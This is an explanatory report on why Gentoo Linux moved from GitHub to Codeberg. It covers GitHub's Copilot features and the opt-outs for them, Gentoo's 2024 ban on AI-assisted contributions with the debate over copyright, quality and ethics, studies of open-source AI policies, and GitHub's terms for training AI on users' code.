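The table is based on GitHub's documentation from July to October 2026, except for two older entries. The information on issue labelling comes from Gooding in May 2025, and the write permission requirement comes from GitHub's July 2025 documentation.

| Feature | Who triggers it | What appears in the repository | Labelled? | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
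| Buttons and prompts | GitHub | Nothing, but visitors see them on the page | Yes | Each user, for their own account |
| Requested review | A person with access to Copilot reviews | Comments and suggested fixes | Yes, with Copilot as reviewer | Repository administrators and organisation owners, for people they have not authorised |
| Automatic review | The author's own setting, or a rule of the repository or organisation | The same comments, without a request each time | Yes, with Copilot as reviewer | Authors for their own setting; administrators and owners for their rules and for unauthorised users |
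| Issue drafted with Copilot | The person reporting the problem | An issue | Not reliably | Repository administrators, but only by restricting or closing issues for everyone outside |
| Agent's pull request | A person with the agent and write permission | A draft pull request | Yes, with Copilot as author | Users for their own repositories; organisation owners and enterprise administrators for theirs |

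By late 2026, maintainers could refuse most of what Copilot itself posts. They could not remove the Copilot buttons that other people see or block text that someone had generated and submitted as their own. Maintainers had less control in 2025, the year Gentoo was writing about.

### What maintainers asked for in 2025

Andi McClure, a software developer, saw the two announcements of 19 May 2025 on GitHub's front page and posted a request to GitHub's feedback forum, "Allow us to block Copilot-generated issues (and PRs) from our own repositories". The request drew more than 500 upvotes in less than a day, Gooding reported. McClure considered machine-written submissions a waste of her time and a violation of her projects' codes of conduct. She said they also wasted the submitters' time, because she would close them without a reply.

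McClure asked for a checkbox that would block GitHub's own Copilot tools in a repository or across an account. Letting people block Copilot like any other user would have been even simpler, but users who tried to block the accounts "copilot" and "copilot-pull-request-reviewer" found that it had no effect. If McClure's reading was right, GitHub had deliberately exempted Copilot from blocking. She warned that if GitHub refused her request, she might close issues and pull requests on her repositories and move issue hosting to a site such as Codeberg. Gentoo's own thread about the future of its GitHub presence began five weeks later.

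In August another user filed a bug report because people could not disable Copilot's code reviews. By early September McClure's request was the forum's most popular discussion of the previous 12 months and the bug report was second, according to a Register article excerpted in Slashdot's *Some Angry GitHub Users Are Rebelling Against GitHub's Forced Copilot AI Features*. GitHub had answered neither. McClure told The Register that the Copilot prompts were effectively advertisements for a product she would never touch. She also thought people had gone from complaining about Copilot to leaving GitHub when it stopped being a distinct subsidiary that summer and became part of Microsoft's CoreAI group.

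The votes come from people annoyed enough to visit a feedback forum, so they don't measure how GitHub's users in general feel about Copilot. But they clearly show what GitHub's most engaged users would like to switch off, and three and a half months is a long time to leave the top request unanswered.

### What GitHub gave them in 2026

On 13 February 2026 GitHub introduced two settings, described in its *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). One turns pull requests off, and the other allows only collaborators, meaning people with write access, to open them. In its forum announcement, *New release*, GitHub wrote that for years it had assumed "if a repository is public, it should accept pull requests from anyone". It gave mirrors as an example of repositories that don't need pull requests.

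Gentoo's Council asked in July 2025 whether GitHub would let it turn off pull requests. The option became available three days before Gentoo opened its mirror on Codeberg. It lets a project that is leaving, like Gentoo, keep a mirror on GitHub without reviewing pull requests there. But it also hides all existing pull requests, so readers who followed the links in Gentoo's commit messages would no longer find the discussion. Restricting pull requests to collaborators suits Gentoo better, because everyone can still read the old ones and comment on them. Gentoo's developers would lose nothing, since they push straight to Gentoo's own servers.

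Neither setting helps a project that wants to stay on GitHub. Gentoo used GitHub to reach outside contributors, and these settings can keep out unwanted Copilot work only by refusing all of those contributors. One commenter on GitHub's announcement called the feature "anti-OSS" (against open source software) for this reason, and asked GitHub to detect pull requests from AI agents so that owners could block only those. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) found no direct answer from GitHub's staff to this request. Other commenters were delighted, including one who had wanted to disable pull requests for years.

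Smaller changes followed in the spring. In April, GitHub began letting moderators mark hidden comments as "Low Quality" and showing each contributor's role in the project in the list of pull requests (GitHub, 2026). GitHub also announced in its changelog that administrators can now archive a pull request, which closes it and removes it from public view.

In June GitHub added a limit on how many pull requests a person without write access may have open at once. *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) describes a bypass list for trusted contributors, who can exceed the limit without getting write access. Since August an organisation can set one limit for all its repositories, according to *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026). A limit with a bypass list is closer to what Gentoo would need if it stayed on GitHub. A newcomer with an AI agent could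 no longer open 50 pull requests in an afternoon, while the handful of outsiders who maintain many packages could go on the list.

GitHub counts pull requests by Copilot or any other agent towards the limit of the person using the agent, but it doesn't count drafts. Copilot's agent opens its pull requests as drafts, so they don't count until somebody marks them as ready for review. When a developer asked about drafts in general, GitHub's Camilla Moraes replied that maintainers can filter them out and that GitHub was open to revisiting the decision not to count them.

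Another problem for Gentoo is GitHub's proposal, in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, to automatically exempt contributors who have already had a pull request merged in the same repository. GitHub shows Gentoo's accepted requests as closed rather than merged, so a contributor with a hundred accepted ebuilds may have no merged pull requests. Gentoo would presumably have to maintain its list by hand.

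All of these controls limit people or quantities. McClure had asked for a way to tell GitHub that a project didn't want Copilot's work. The closest options are the opt-out for the agent and the restriction on reviews, which administrators have to find and turn on separately. A single switch for GitHub's own tools would have been much easier to provide than a general ban on AI-written code, because GitHub runs Copilot and can tell when a user invokes it on the site. GitHub can't detect all AI-written code, so a general ban would depend on contributors being honest, as it would on any forge.

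### GitHub's case for Copilot

GitHub presents Copilot's reviews as help for people who have too much code to check. In *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, GitHub said it aimed to "help developers move faster while maintaining the trust and quality that great software demands". It reported that use had grown tenfold since the launch in April 2025, that Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that more than 12,000 organisations had set it to review every pull request automatically.

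According to the same post, Copilot commented in 71% of reviews and posted nothing in the rest, on the principle that "Silence is better than noise". Reviews averaged about 5.1 comments. GitHub also switched to a more advanced model, which raised the rate of positive feedback by 6% but made reviews take 16% longer, a tradeoff GitHub considered worthwhile.

The 12,000 organisations are good evidence that some people want the feature, but the figures are weaker evidence on whether volunteers want it in their projects. GitHub doesn't separate requested reviews from automatic ones, or companies from volunteer projects. Its measure of quality also depends partly on readers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of comments, and maintainers who don't want Copilot comments may not bother to rate them.

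GitHub largely agrees with the maintainers' diagnosis of the problem with AI-made contributions. Ashley Wolf, its director of open source programs, wrote in GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) that "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." The title refers to 1993, when new users began arriving on the discussion network Usenet all year round instead of only with each September's students. Wolf cited curl, a widely used program for transferring data, among the projects that had reacted. Its maintainers had ended their rewards programme for security reports after a flood of AI-written ones, each of which took hours to check. Wolf called such responses rational.

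She argued against going much further, saying that restrictions can hit well-meaning first-time contributors hardest, which is why GitHub made its controls optional, and that a site with only "blocks and bans" would become a fortress. The post attributes the volume to generative AI in general and doesn't mention Copilot, although GitHub had invited users to create issues with it nine months earlier. In June Wolf added that developers now merged over 90 million pull requests a month across GitHub, up from about 25 million in January 2023. These figures show how much busier the site has become, but they count only accepted work, so they can't show how much of the increase is junk.

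GitHub also expects the change to be permanent. In the summary of another post for maintainers, *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, it promises advice on the instructions and limits a project can set for AI contributors that are "already in your queue". This is practical help for projects that want to manage AI contributions, but Gentoo doesn't accept them at all, so it needs something GitHub has shown little interest in building.

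### How much of Gentoo's complaint holds up

Gentoo's word "continuous" is fair, because between January 2025 and Gentoo's review a year later, GitHub added or promoted Copilot on the home page, in code reviews, in issue forms and as an agent, and users publicly objected each time. The phrase "for our repositories" also has a basis in the documentation, since GitHub made the agent available in repositories whose owners had not asked for it and let outsiders use Copilot's reviews there. For at least part of 2025, maintainers had reason to think they could not refuse Copilot, because blocking its accounts had no effect and GitHub left their two most popular requests unanswered.

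"Force Copilot usage" is closer to what the documents show if it means that GitHub kept putting Copilot in front of Gentoo's developers and made it tedious to get rid of. The phrase goes too far if it means that they had to use Copilot, because they could review and merge every contribution without it, and they did most of that work outside GitHub anyway. GitHub's practice of training on individual users' Copilot sessions unless they opt out came too late to be part of the complaint. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* dates it to April 2026.

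Gentoo's public statements don't show which Copilot feature annoyed its developers most, or whether the owners of its GitHub organisation had tried the available opt-outs. The owners may also have received emails or prompts that ordinary visitors never saw. Judging by how the features work, Copilot's reviews are a more likely cause than its agent, since any contributor with a subscription could trigger them on Gentoo's mirror. Copilot posts its reviews publicly under its own name, so anyone could count them on the mirror while Gentoo keeps its old pull requests visible.

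## Gentoo's ban on AI-assisted contributions

Gentoo banned AI-assisted contributions on 14 April 2024, fifteen months before its Council discussed leaving GitHub. Michał Górny proposed the ban and later put the GitHub question on the Council's agenda. The ban covers work sent through any forge, by email or through the bug tracker, and it applies to Gentoo's own developers too.

### How the Council adopted the rule

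In *RFC*, a message to the developers' mailing list on 27 February, Górny (2024) asked Gentoo to forbid the use of ChatGPT, Copilot and similar tools for writing ebuilds, code, documentation, messages or bug reports. Most of the first replies were brief and supportive. The Council discussed the idea on 10 March but did not vote, because nobody had written a specific motion and members did not agree on a measure (Gentoo Council, 2024). Górny wrote a motion on 21 March.

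The Gentoo Council voted six to none for the ban on 14 April (Gentoo Council, 2024). The seventh member, Andreas Hüttel, was absent but had backed the proposal on the mailing list. The motion made it "expressly forbidden to contribute to Gentoo any content" that was "created with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools". Górny (2024) announced the policy to developers two days later in *AI policy approved*.

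"Any content" covers much more than code, and "assistance" covers more than work written entirely by a machine. "Natural Language Processing" is an odd term for a rule about programming tools, since it names the research field that deals with human language. In the message containing the motion, Górny explained that the wording covers all ChatGPT-type models, including Copilot, but leaves room for more specific uses of machine learning.

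The Council can revisit the rule if somebody makes a case for a tool "that does not pose copyright, ethical and quality concerns". Several members said at the meeting that they did not intend the ban to be permanent, at least in its current form. The condition is still hard to meet, since even a tool that wrote flawless ebuilds would resolve only the quality concern. The day after the vote, Jérôme Carretero suggested requiring that the tool and all its training data be free software, that anyone be able to repeat the training and get an identical result, and that a person review and label whatever the tool produces. The companies behind the best-known coding assistants don't publish their training data, so their tools would not meet the first requirement.

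The rule was not on the agenda when the Council met in February and March 2026, according to Gentoo's summaries of both meetings. Gentoo's wiki page on the policy keeps the 2024 wording and adds a clarification that Gentoo may still package software that other people write.

### Copyright

Companies train language models on huge amounts of copyrighted material, and Górny thought there was a good chance that the tools would produce something Gentoo could not legally use. Eli Schwartz, another participant, explained that a model may have learned from ebuilds in strangers' GitHub repositories, under unknown licences, and may reproduce one for a Gentoo contributor. Even free licences tend to require a copyright notice, which the model would have to include. Sam James, a Council member, added that anyone who builds a product on Gentoo would inherit the problem.

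Rich Freeman objected that Gentoo already required contributors to sign off their commits, so it could simply remind them what they were signing. Ulrich Müller, also on the Council, replied that the ban overlapped with this rule but that a clarification was badly needed. Kenton Groombridge pointed out that people can hardly verify the origin of code that AI tools produce.

Groombridge's reply is the better one because, under Gentoo's certificate, a contributor who builds on earlier work certifies its licence only "to the best of my knowledge". Someone who doesn't know where Copilot's suggestion came from could sign that honestly, and the ban closes this gap. Supporters of a ban in Debian, another Linux distribution, made a similar argument in 2026. They wrote in Debian's *General Resolution* that Debian rejects human work of unclear copyright status, so it should not make an exception for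 the output of language models.

Robin Johnson, who runs Gentoo's infrastructure, raised almost the opposite problem, that enough unmarked AI-generated material might undermine Gentoo's copyright in the larger work. The US Copyright Office held at the time that AI-generated works could not be copyrighted. Johnson, who disclosed that he worked for a company that rents out processors for AI, preferred a temporary ban until the courts had settled the matter. Freeman expected the courts to take a long time and annoy everybody. He saw the practical danger as a dispute over a piece of boilerplate code, which could cost Gentoo more than the code was worth even if Gentoo won.

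The risk looks small for a routine version update like the one for Bear, because so little of the file changes. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports that the AI policy of Godot, a game engine project, presumes changes of under 15 lines to be trivial and considers them generally too small for copyright. Courts do not have to share that presumption. The copyright argument is stronger for documentation and for larger programs such as Portage.

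### Quality

Górny called language models "really great at generating plausibly looking bullshit". He accepted that a careful person could get good help from them, but did not think Gentoo could count on every contributor being careful. Critics replied that carelessness was nothing new. According to heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, one forum user asked whether Gentoo should also ban Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site from which programmers have long copied code they don't understand.

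Arthur Zamarin, a Gentoo developer, had tried to teach a language model to write ebuilds. After much explaining, it produced a passable one for a Python package, about as good as the blank template his editor supplies. Its ebuilds for programs written in Go or Rust, or built with CMake or Meson, were garbage. Its output included a nonexistent processor architecture, "intel80386", and gave the correct licence about 60% of the time.

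That was a fair test of the tools he had in early 2024, but it doesn't show what they could do in late 2026. Johnson wrote in the same discussion that the best models could probably already beat most contributors if they had feedback from automated checks. Coding agents now work this way. They run programs, read the errors and complete whole tasks, so an agent can build Bear and run pkgcheck on its ebuild before anyone looks at it. Gentoo can no longer defend the ban by arguing that AI writes bad ebuilds, though it can still argue that someone has to check them.

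curl, whose maintainers gave up paying for security reports in January 2026, is the usual example of what checking costs. Its reward programme had been a success. It had turned up about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, the founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack. Then one week in January began with seven reports in sixteen hours. Some described real bugs and took a good while to deal with, but none was a vulnerability, Stenberg wrote in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026). He stopped the payments to remove the incentive to send in badly researched reports, "AI generated or not".

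Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI reports that had led to corrections, according to an interview excerpted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. He has since described a shift from "AI slop" to "high quality chaos" that began around March 2026. Within a few months the reports had improved, but there were still too many of them. curl's experience therefore supports Gentoo's worry about reviewers' time better than its worry about nonsense. The comparison is imperfect because curl offered money for reports, while nobody gets paid for a Gentoo ebuild.

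The best measurements of how AI affects review come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a firm whose management had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, the researchers estimated an increase of 1.8 times for pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. AI-authored changes were accepted as often as others, although they were about 56% longer.

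This counts against the expectation that AI code will break things, but the firm also changed how it reviewed the extra work. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues caution that acceptance means less once review becomes lenient or automated. Reverts are also a crude measure, since they count only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Human reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-authored changes and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance.

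People looked at a smaller share of pull requests, but because output doubled, they still looked at about 1.5 times as many as before (2 × 68 ÷ 89). Gentoo would find this hard to copy because it relies on volunteers, and one of its developers has to take responsibility for every outside commit. Gentoo could give some of the reviewing to AI, as the company did, but that would add AI-written comments to a project that bans AI-written content.

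Reviewers elsewhere already appear to look less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The fall in the second group suggests that AI is not the only cause, but that group may well include many pull requests where AI use left no trace.

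### Ethics

Górny's third reason for the ban was the harm he believed AI was doing. He accused AI companies of caring about neither copyright nor people, and blamed the AI boom for wasted energy, layoffs, the exploitation of IT workers, spam and the decay of the web.

Freeman advised against taking a stand because Gentoo had already written down its ethics in its Social Contract, the project's statement of principles. Freeman also argued that Gentoo would end up alone if it drove away a tenth of its community over each new issue. Marek Szuba agreed with Górny about AI but would have left the point out, because Gentoo had not condemned the Russian invasion of Ukraine. James did not find the comparison helpful. Zamarin, who supported the ban, doubted the claim about layoffs and thought companies were using AI as an excuse to cut budgets.

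The argument about energy went on longest. A participant called Duncan thought that a distribution whose users mostly compile their own programs shouldn't complain about wasted computation. Górny asked for figures comparing Gentoo's energy use with that of data centres, but Duncan had none. Schwartz answered that Gentoo had offered ready-made packages since December 2023, so its users could choose not to use the energy. Johnson cited the 2,638 megawatt-hours Meta had used to develop the four sizes of its LLaMA model, which he calculated to be the yearly energy use of 118 average people. That is modest for a tool with many users, but it covers only one early family of models and excludes the energy needed to run them.

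None of this refutes the ethical objection, which depends on what Gentoo's members care about. That objection makes the ban more durable. Better models resolve the concern about quality and court rulings may resolve the one about copyright, but neither would change Górny's opinion of the companies.

### Trust, sign-off and review

James supported the ban but worried that it was "slightly performative", since Gentoo could not enforce it. Górny agreed that nobody could reliably detect AI-assisted work, and he did not want Gentoo to pursue everything that looked like it. The point was to state that Gentoo did not want such contributions and "to kindly ask users not to do that".

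Matt Jolly, the most thorough critic in the discussion, argued that the ban would accomplish little because people who abuse the tools would ignore it and Gentoo already had ways of rejecting bad work. Schwartz replied that Gentoo writes its rules for people of good faith, and that telling them what not to send reduces the number of submissions developers have to review. Peter Böhm, a moderator of Gentoo's forum, had another use for a clear rule. A chatbot had made 76 posts there, and he had found nothing in the guidelines that prohibited it. His colleagues told him that its posts were bad enough to break the existing rules, but he still wondered how he would handle a bot whose posts made sense.

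In practice, the ban depends on three people doing their part, or two if the contributor is also a developer. The contributor has to know the rule and follow it. The sign-off is a weak reminder, because its text concerns licences and doesn't mention AI. A reviewer may notice something odd, such as a dependency that doesn't exist. The developer who applies the commit is responsible for it. Some coding agents also add a line to the commit message that lists the agent as co-author, which may reveal AI use by a contributor who has never heard of the ban.

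According to LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg tried stricter methods at curl. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four did, people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little. Gentoo's softer approach at least doesn't waste effort on enforcement that mostly failed at curl, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted ebuilds are already in Gentoo's repository.

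### Hard cases

The Council adopted a one-sentence ban and left the details to the wiki. The answers below follow from the ban's wording and the discussion, and Gentoo has confirmed only some of them.

| Case | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot completes lines of an ebuild | No | Górny named Copilot when he proposed the motion |
| An editor completes a variable name from a fixed list | Yes | The editor uses no language model |
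| DeepL translates a contributor's bug report | Probably not | DeepL is a language tool, but nobody settled the question |
| A chatbot explains a build system and the contributor then writes the ebuild alone | Unclear | It depends on how far "assistance" stretches |
| A person writes an ebuild for a program that its developers wrote with AI | Yes | The wiki page allows it |
| A developer copies an AI-written fix from such a program into Gentoo's repository | Unclear | The fix comes from outside, but Gentoo would carry it as its own file |

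Müller brought up DeepL, an online translation service, and saw little copyright risk in it, but Górny strongly suspected that its makers had trained it on copyrighted translations. Another participant, a machine learning engineer, cited the translation models in Mozilla's Firefox browser as ethical examples, which might make them the best candidates for an exception. One opponent of the ban said he was using a translator to take part in the discussion.

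The ban clearly covers autocompletion with Copilot, but it is less clear whether it covers a tool limited to one project's code. James was mostly willing to accept such a tool. Górny wanted to know whether its makers had trained it only on that code, or had trained it on everything and then filtered its suggestions. He doubted that anyone could trust a tool that relied on filtering.

The hardest case was Jolly's. He was recovering from a repetitive strain injury, did not know whether he would ever type as he used to, and wanted a model to fill in boilerplate for him. Schwartz was unsympathetic and answered that dictation software helps a person type without supplying the content. James could imagine allowing AI to polish commit messages for somebody in Jolly's position, but he could not think of wording that would permit this and little else. The Council passed the motion without an exception.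 *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026), a study of such policies, proposes the principle that projects should not shut out people who could not take part without AI. By that standard, Gentoo's rule has a real drawback, which participants in the 2024 debate identified before the vote.

The exemption for packaging was unavoidable. The Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted code, and a distribution that refused every program containing it would soon have few programs left to ship. Górny hoped to add "made by real people" to Gentoo's list of advantages, but because of the exemption, that can describe only the parts of the distribution that Gentoo writes itself.

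### Why the ban sits badly with GitHub

Gentoo's posts about the move to Codeberg don't mention the ban, so any connection between them is an inference, though a fairly easy one to make. Gentoo asks contributors not to use AI and trusts them to comply, which is harder when GitHub keeps offering them Copilot for drafting issues and changes. For example, a newcomer who submits an update to the nano ebuild through GitHub, has Copilot review it and accepts a correction would break Gentoo's rule, even though she only used a tool the site offered her.

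Codeberg does not offer Copilot, and it adopted its own rule on AI in July 2026. Gentoo's move therefore reduces accidental violations of its ban more than deliberate ones.

The ban probably explains why Gentoo's developers reacted so badly to GitHub's promotion of Copilot, since a button that most projects would consider clutter was advertising something Gentoo forbids. But the ban did not force Gentoo to leave. The project stayed on GitHub with the ban in place for fifteen months before the Council took up the question, and many projects with similar rules have stayed on the site.

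### Where Gentoo stands among other projects

Three studies from 2026 compare free software projects' rules on AI-assisted contributions. The first, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), covers the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars (users' bookmarks) that were still active and had at least 100 commits. Hora and Robbes searched the contribution guides for words such as "LLM", looked for separate AI policy files, and read the results to remove false matches. They found 118 policies, of which 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged them. One of these policies, a ban at the database tool PostgREST, is worded almost exactly like Gentoo's.

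With Stefano Zacchiroli, they doubled the sample to 2,000 repositories and added 36 well-known projects and organisations, which gave them 281 policies in total. The three researchers sorted these by hand. When two of them classified the same 30 policies separately, they agreed on 90% of the labels. Hora and colleagues found that 76.2% of the policies permit AI in code contributions, 7.1% encourage it and 14.9% forbid it. Permission usually comes with conditions, and about two thirds of the policies require a person to understand, test or review the work. Only 15 policies (5.3%) explicitly forbid AI in every kind of contribution, as Gentoo does.

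The two results are not comparable enough to show a trend towards permission, because the first study's "discouraged" group included statements milder than "forbidden", and the second sample was larger and partly hand-picked. The percentages describe only projects that have a policy. Of the 2,000 popular repositories, 245 had one, or about 12%. The rest may accept AI, reject it case by case or never have discussed it.

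Gentoo is in a minority, but it was also early. Hora and colleagues found 92 AI policy files among the 10,000 most popular repositories, eight created in 2025 and 84 in 2026. Debian's developers did not vote until August 2026, when they ranked nine options. They preferred allowing AI-assisted contributions with conditions to banning them through Debian's Social Contract by 273 votes to 111, according to Debian's tally (2026). They also preferred conditional permission to a softer proposal to reject language models "as far as practical", by 257 to 125.

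Robles and German studied why projects ban AI. They combined the 118 policies from the first study with a list of 106 that volunteers had collected, and had 209 projects after removing duplicates. An AI model made a first pass through the texts, and the researchers checked every case by hand. They found 42 bans, most of them with several reasons. They warn against using their figures to estimate how common bans are, because the volunteers' list leans towards restrictive projects.

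| Reason for the ban | Projects (of 42) | In Górny's proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 34 | No |
| Code quality | 33 | Yes |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | Yes |
| Contributors cannot certify authorship | 15 | No, but others raised it |
| Trust and community | 15 | Partly, in "made by real people" |
| Contributors' learning | 14 | No |
| Ethics | 8 | Yes |
| Security | 3 | No |

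Górny's three reasons don't include the most common one, the burden on reviewers, although James mentioned in the discussion that maintainers elsewhere were tired of AI spam. The omission is mostly due to timing. In February 2024, one developer welcomed the ban as a clear position to take before the problem reached Gentoo. If the Council wrote the rule again now, the burden on reviewers would be its best argument, and He and colleagues' figures would support it better than anything available in 2024.

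Few projects, by contrast, cite ethics as a reason, and Robles and German expect those that do to be the least likely to change their minds as the tools improve. Gentoo included ethics in its condition for revisiting the ban, so its Council would have to change that condition before admitting a tool that was accurate and lawful but didn't address the ethical concerns.

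## Whether leaving GitHub keeps code out of AI training

On 16 February 2026 Phoronix, a Linux news site, reported in *Gentoo Linux Begins Codeberg Migration In Moving Away From GitHub, Avoiding Copilot* that Gentoo wanted to leave because Microsoft trains Copilot on GitHub repositories. Six weeks earlier, Gentoo itself had said it was leaving because GitHub kept trying to "force Copilot usage" on its repositories. Many people who dislike Copilot have both complaints. A project can avoid Copilot's prompts and reviews by sending its contributors to another site, but keeping companies from training on its code is much harder when anybody may download it.

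PC Gamer, which also brought up training, credited Phoronix for the news, so the two reports are not independent. Linux Journal's *Gentoo Charts a New Path* listed training among the topics open source communities were debating, but did not attribute that worry to Gentoo specifically. heise online and It's FOSS gave only the published reason.

Some Gentoo developers object to how companies train these models, since copyright was one of the grounds for the 2024 ban. But Gentoo did not give training as a reason for the move in its January review, its February post or the summary of the July 2025 Council meeting. Three years before that meeting, its developers had discussed leaving GitHub over training, and most of those who spoke up thought leaving would achieve nothing.

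### The debate of July 2022

The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit that supports free software projects, was urging developers to leave GitHub that summer because of Copilot. People still cite its campaign, Give Up GitHub, when they want a project to move, as one OpenWrt user did in *Move away from GitHub*.

On 14 July, Gentoo developer William Hubbs opened the thread "rfc: github's copilot feature" and copied in the Council and the trustees. He was worried about the GPL, the licence on Gentoo's ebuilds. The GPL lets anyone copy and change the code, but whoever distributes a changed version has to pass on the same rights. If Copilot learned from GPL code and then offered pieces of it to a company writing proprietary software, the company could distribute them without passing on those rights. Hubbs asked whether Gentoo was "ok with" that.

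Rich Freeman (2022) sympathised but could not see what leaving would change, because Gentoo's code would "inevitably" still be on GitHub. He also doubted the copyright argument, writing that a programmer's brain is a neural network that has learned from copyrighted textbooks and from the code of every past employer. The comparison works for general skill but less well for copying, since a programmer who types out a former employer's file from memory can still infringe its copyright.

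John Helmert III questioned the word "inevitably". If most of Gentoo's activity moved elsewhere, he saw no reason to keep anything in Gentoo's GitHub organisation. Freeman answered that git makes deletion futile. Even if a project stays off GitHub for years, one person can upload a copy with its entire history, which the GPL allows anyone to do.

A participant called Anna objected on more practical grounds that deleting the copies would break syncing for hundreds of users. She added that Gentoo's own public git server was roughly 100 times slower than GitHub because it had no content delivery network, meaning servers around the world that hold copies close to users. Hubbs (2022) replied that Gentoo officially relied only on its own infrastructure, and that users should understand the GitHub copy "could go away any time".

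Matthias Maier (2022) thought Freeman had identified the main point, that Gentoo could not keep a repository out of machine learning and still make it public. He considered it a coincidence that the argument was about GitHub, which at least told people what it was doing. Amazon was launching a competitor to Copilot and had not disclosed how much public code it had used. Roy Bamford agreed that GitHub could take Gentoo's code wherever it was hosted. He added that the GPL makes users responsible for respecting it, and that trying to enforce it in advance would resemble the digital locks that free software supporters detest.

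Ulrich Müller was more critical of Microsoft. He quoted the Conservancy, which had asked why Microsoft had not also trained Copilot on its proprietary code for Office if training raised no licensing concerns. The Conservancy never got an answer. It is a good question, though a company may want to keep its source code secret for reasons unrelated to licensing. In its March 2026 announcement, GitHub wrote that it had been adding data from Microsoft employees' use of Copilot to its training for the past year. That data presumably includes snippets of Microsoft's code, but using it is still far from training on Office.

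Hubbs considered copies uploaded by other people irrelevant, because he was asking about the places where Gentoo itself keeps code and takes contributions. The disagreement was therefore partly about the purpose of leaving GitHub. Freeman and Maier judged leaving by its effect on Copilot's training data, while Hubbs wanted to know what Gentoo was willing to take part in. Górny (2022) also judged it by its effect, and asked whether Gentoo should make "a pointless gesture" whose only result would be harm to its contributors.

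Freeman eventually called it a question of "pragmatics vs principles". Gentoo already supplies free ebuilds that install proprietary programs, although some purists object. He expected that people who couldn't find an ebuild or contribute through GitHub would sooner leave Gentoo than give up proprietary software. James Le Cuirot felt his job made it inappropriate to say much, but he had no problem with moving to GitLab, another forge, as long as Gentoo did it "for the right reasons". The thread stopped on 19 July without a proposal to vote on.

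### Which of the objections apply to the 2026 reason

Freeman and Maier make a strong argument against leaving GitHub over AI training, but it doesn't apply to leaving over pressure to use Copilot. A contributor who opens a pull request on Codeberg doesn't see GitHub's Copilot buttons, and Copilot doesn't review her ebuild, even if Microsoft trains on every line she writes. A stranger's copy of the repository on GitHub doesn't expose her to Copilot either, because she never has to visit it.

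Anna's warning applies whatever the reason for leaving, but only if Gentoo deletes the mirrors that users sync from. It has kept the main one. She also pointed out that one community would struggle to change people's habits against a corporation worth billions, and Gentoo still has that problem in 2026.

Górny's concern about contributors partly applies, since they need another account and have to learn AGit to use Codeberg. But staying on GitHub also excludes some contributors, who refuse to use it. His 2022 message answered a question about GPL code, and the case he made to the Council in 2025 was not about training, so the two don't contradict each other.

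### What GitHub may train on

GitHub announced new terms on 25 March 2026, five weeks after Gentoo opened its Codeberg mirror. The terms have different rules for public code, private code and people's use of Copilot.

| Material | May GitHub train on it? | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Code and comments in public repositories | Yes, under terms effective 27 April 2026 | The licence has no opt-out |
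| Code stored in private repositories | No | No action needed |
| Copilot sessions on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, including work on private code | Yes, since 24 April 2026 | A setting under "Privacy" in the user's account |
| Copilot sessions on the Business and Enterprise plans | No | No action needed |

People who upload content give GitHub and its affiliates, which include Microsoft, a licence to train AI on it. They also waive their moral rights, including the right to attribution, as far as GitHub needs this to use the licence. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) describes the training language as a clarification and the extension to affiliates as new. GitHub built its first models partly from publicly available data, years before it wrote these terms.

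A licence to train doesn't show which repositories GitHub trains on now. It is also unclear how much the licence adds for a project like Gentoo. Uploaders can grant only the rights they have, and GitHub makes them responsible for complying with existing licences. Gentoo's mirror contains the work of hundreds of people, who released it under the GPL and may never have agreed to anything more.

GitHub promises not to train on private repository content "at rest", meaning code that is only stored there. If the owner opens a private file and asks Copilot about it, GitHub may train on the parts sent to Copilot unless the owner has opted out. This distinction matters little to Gentoo because its ebuilds are public.

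Copilot sessions matter more. Until 2026, GitHub did not train on sessions from customers on any plan, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026). Now it may collect what users type, the suggestions they accept or change, the code around the cursor, file names, repository structure and ratings of suggestions. Anyone who had already told GitHub not to collect such data for product improvement remains opted out. Students and teachers with free Pro accounts are exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*. Everyone else on the individual plans can opt out, which stops collection from then on. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, but has promised not to give it to outside AI companies for their own training.

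Moving to another forge doesn't stop this kind of collection. If someone downloads Gentoo's repository from Codeberg and opens the nano ebuild in an editor running Copilot Free, Copilot receives the text around her cursor, and GitHub may train on it unless she has opted out. Gentoo forbids her to submit an ebuild written with Copilot's help, but she breaks no rule if she is only adjusting it for her own computer.

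### What the remaining mirror exposes

As long as Gentoo keeps its GitHub mirror up to date, every new commit soon falls under GitHub's licence, whichever forge it came through. Contributing through Codeberg therefore doesn't change whether the finished ebuild can be used for training.

Moving to Codeberg does make a difference for discussion of the code, because review comments posted there fall outside GitHub's general licence unless somebody copies them to GitHub. That licence covers text as well as code, including comments on pull requests. GitHub excludes issues and discussions from the programme that trains on Copilot sessions, but the general licence has no such exclusion.

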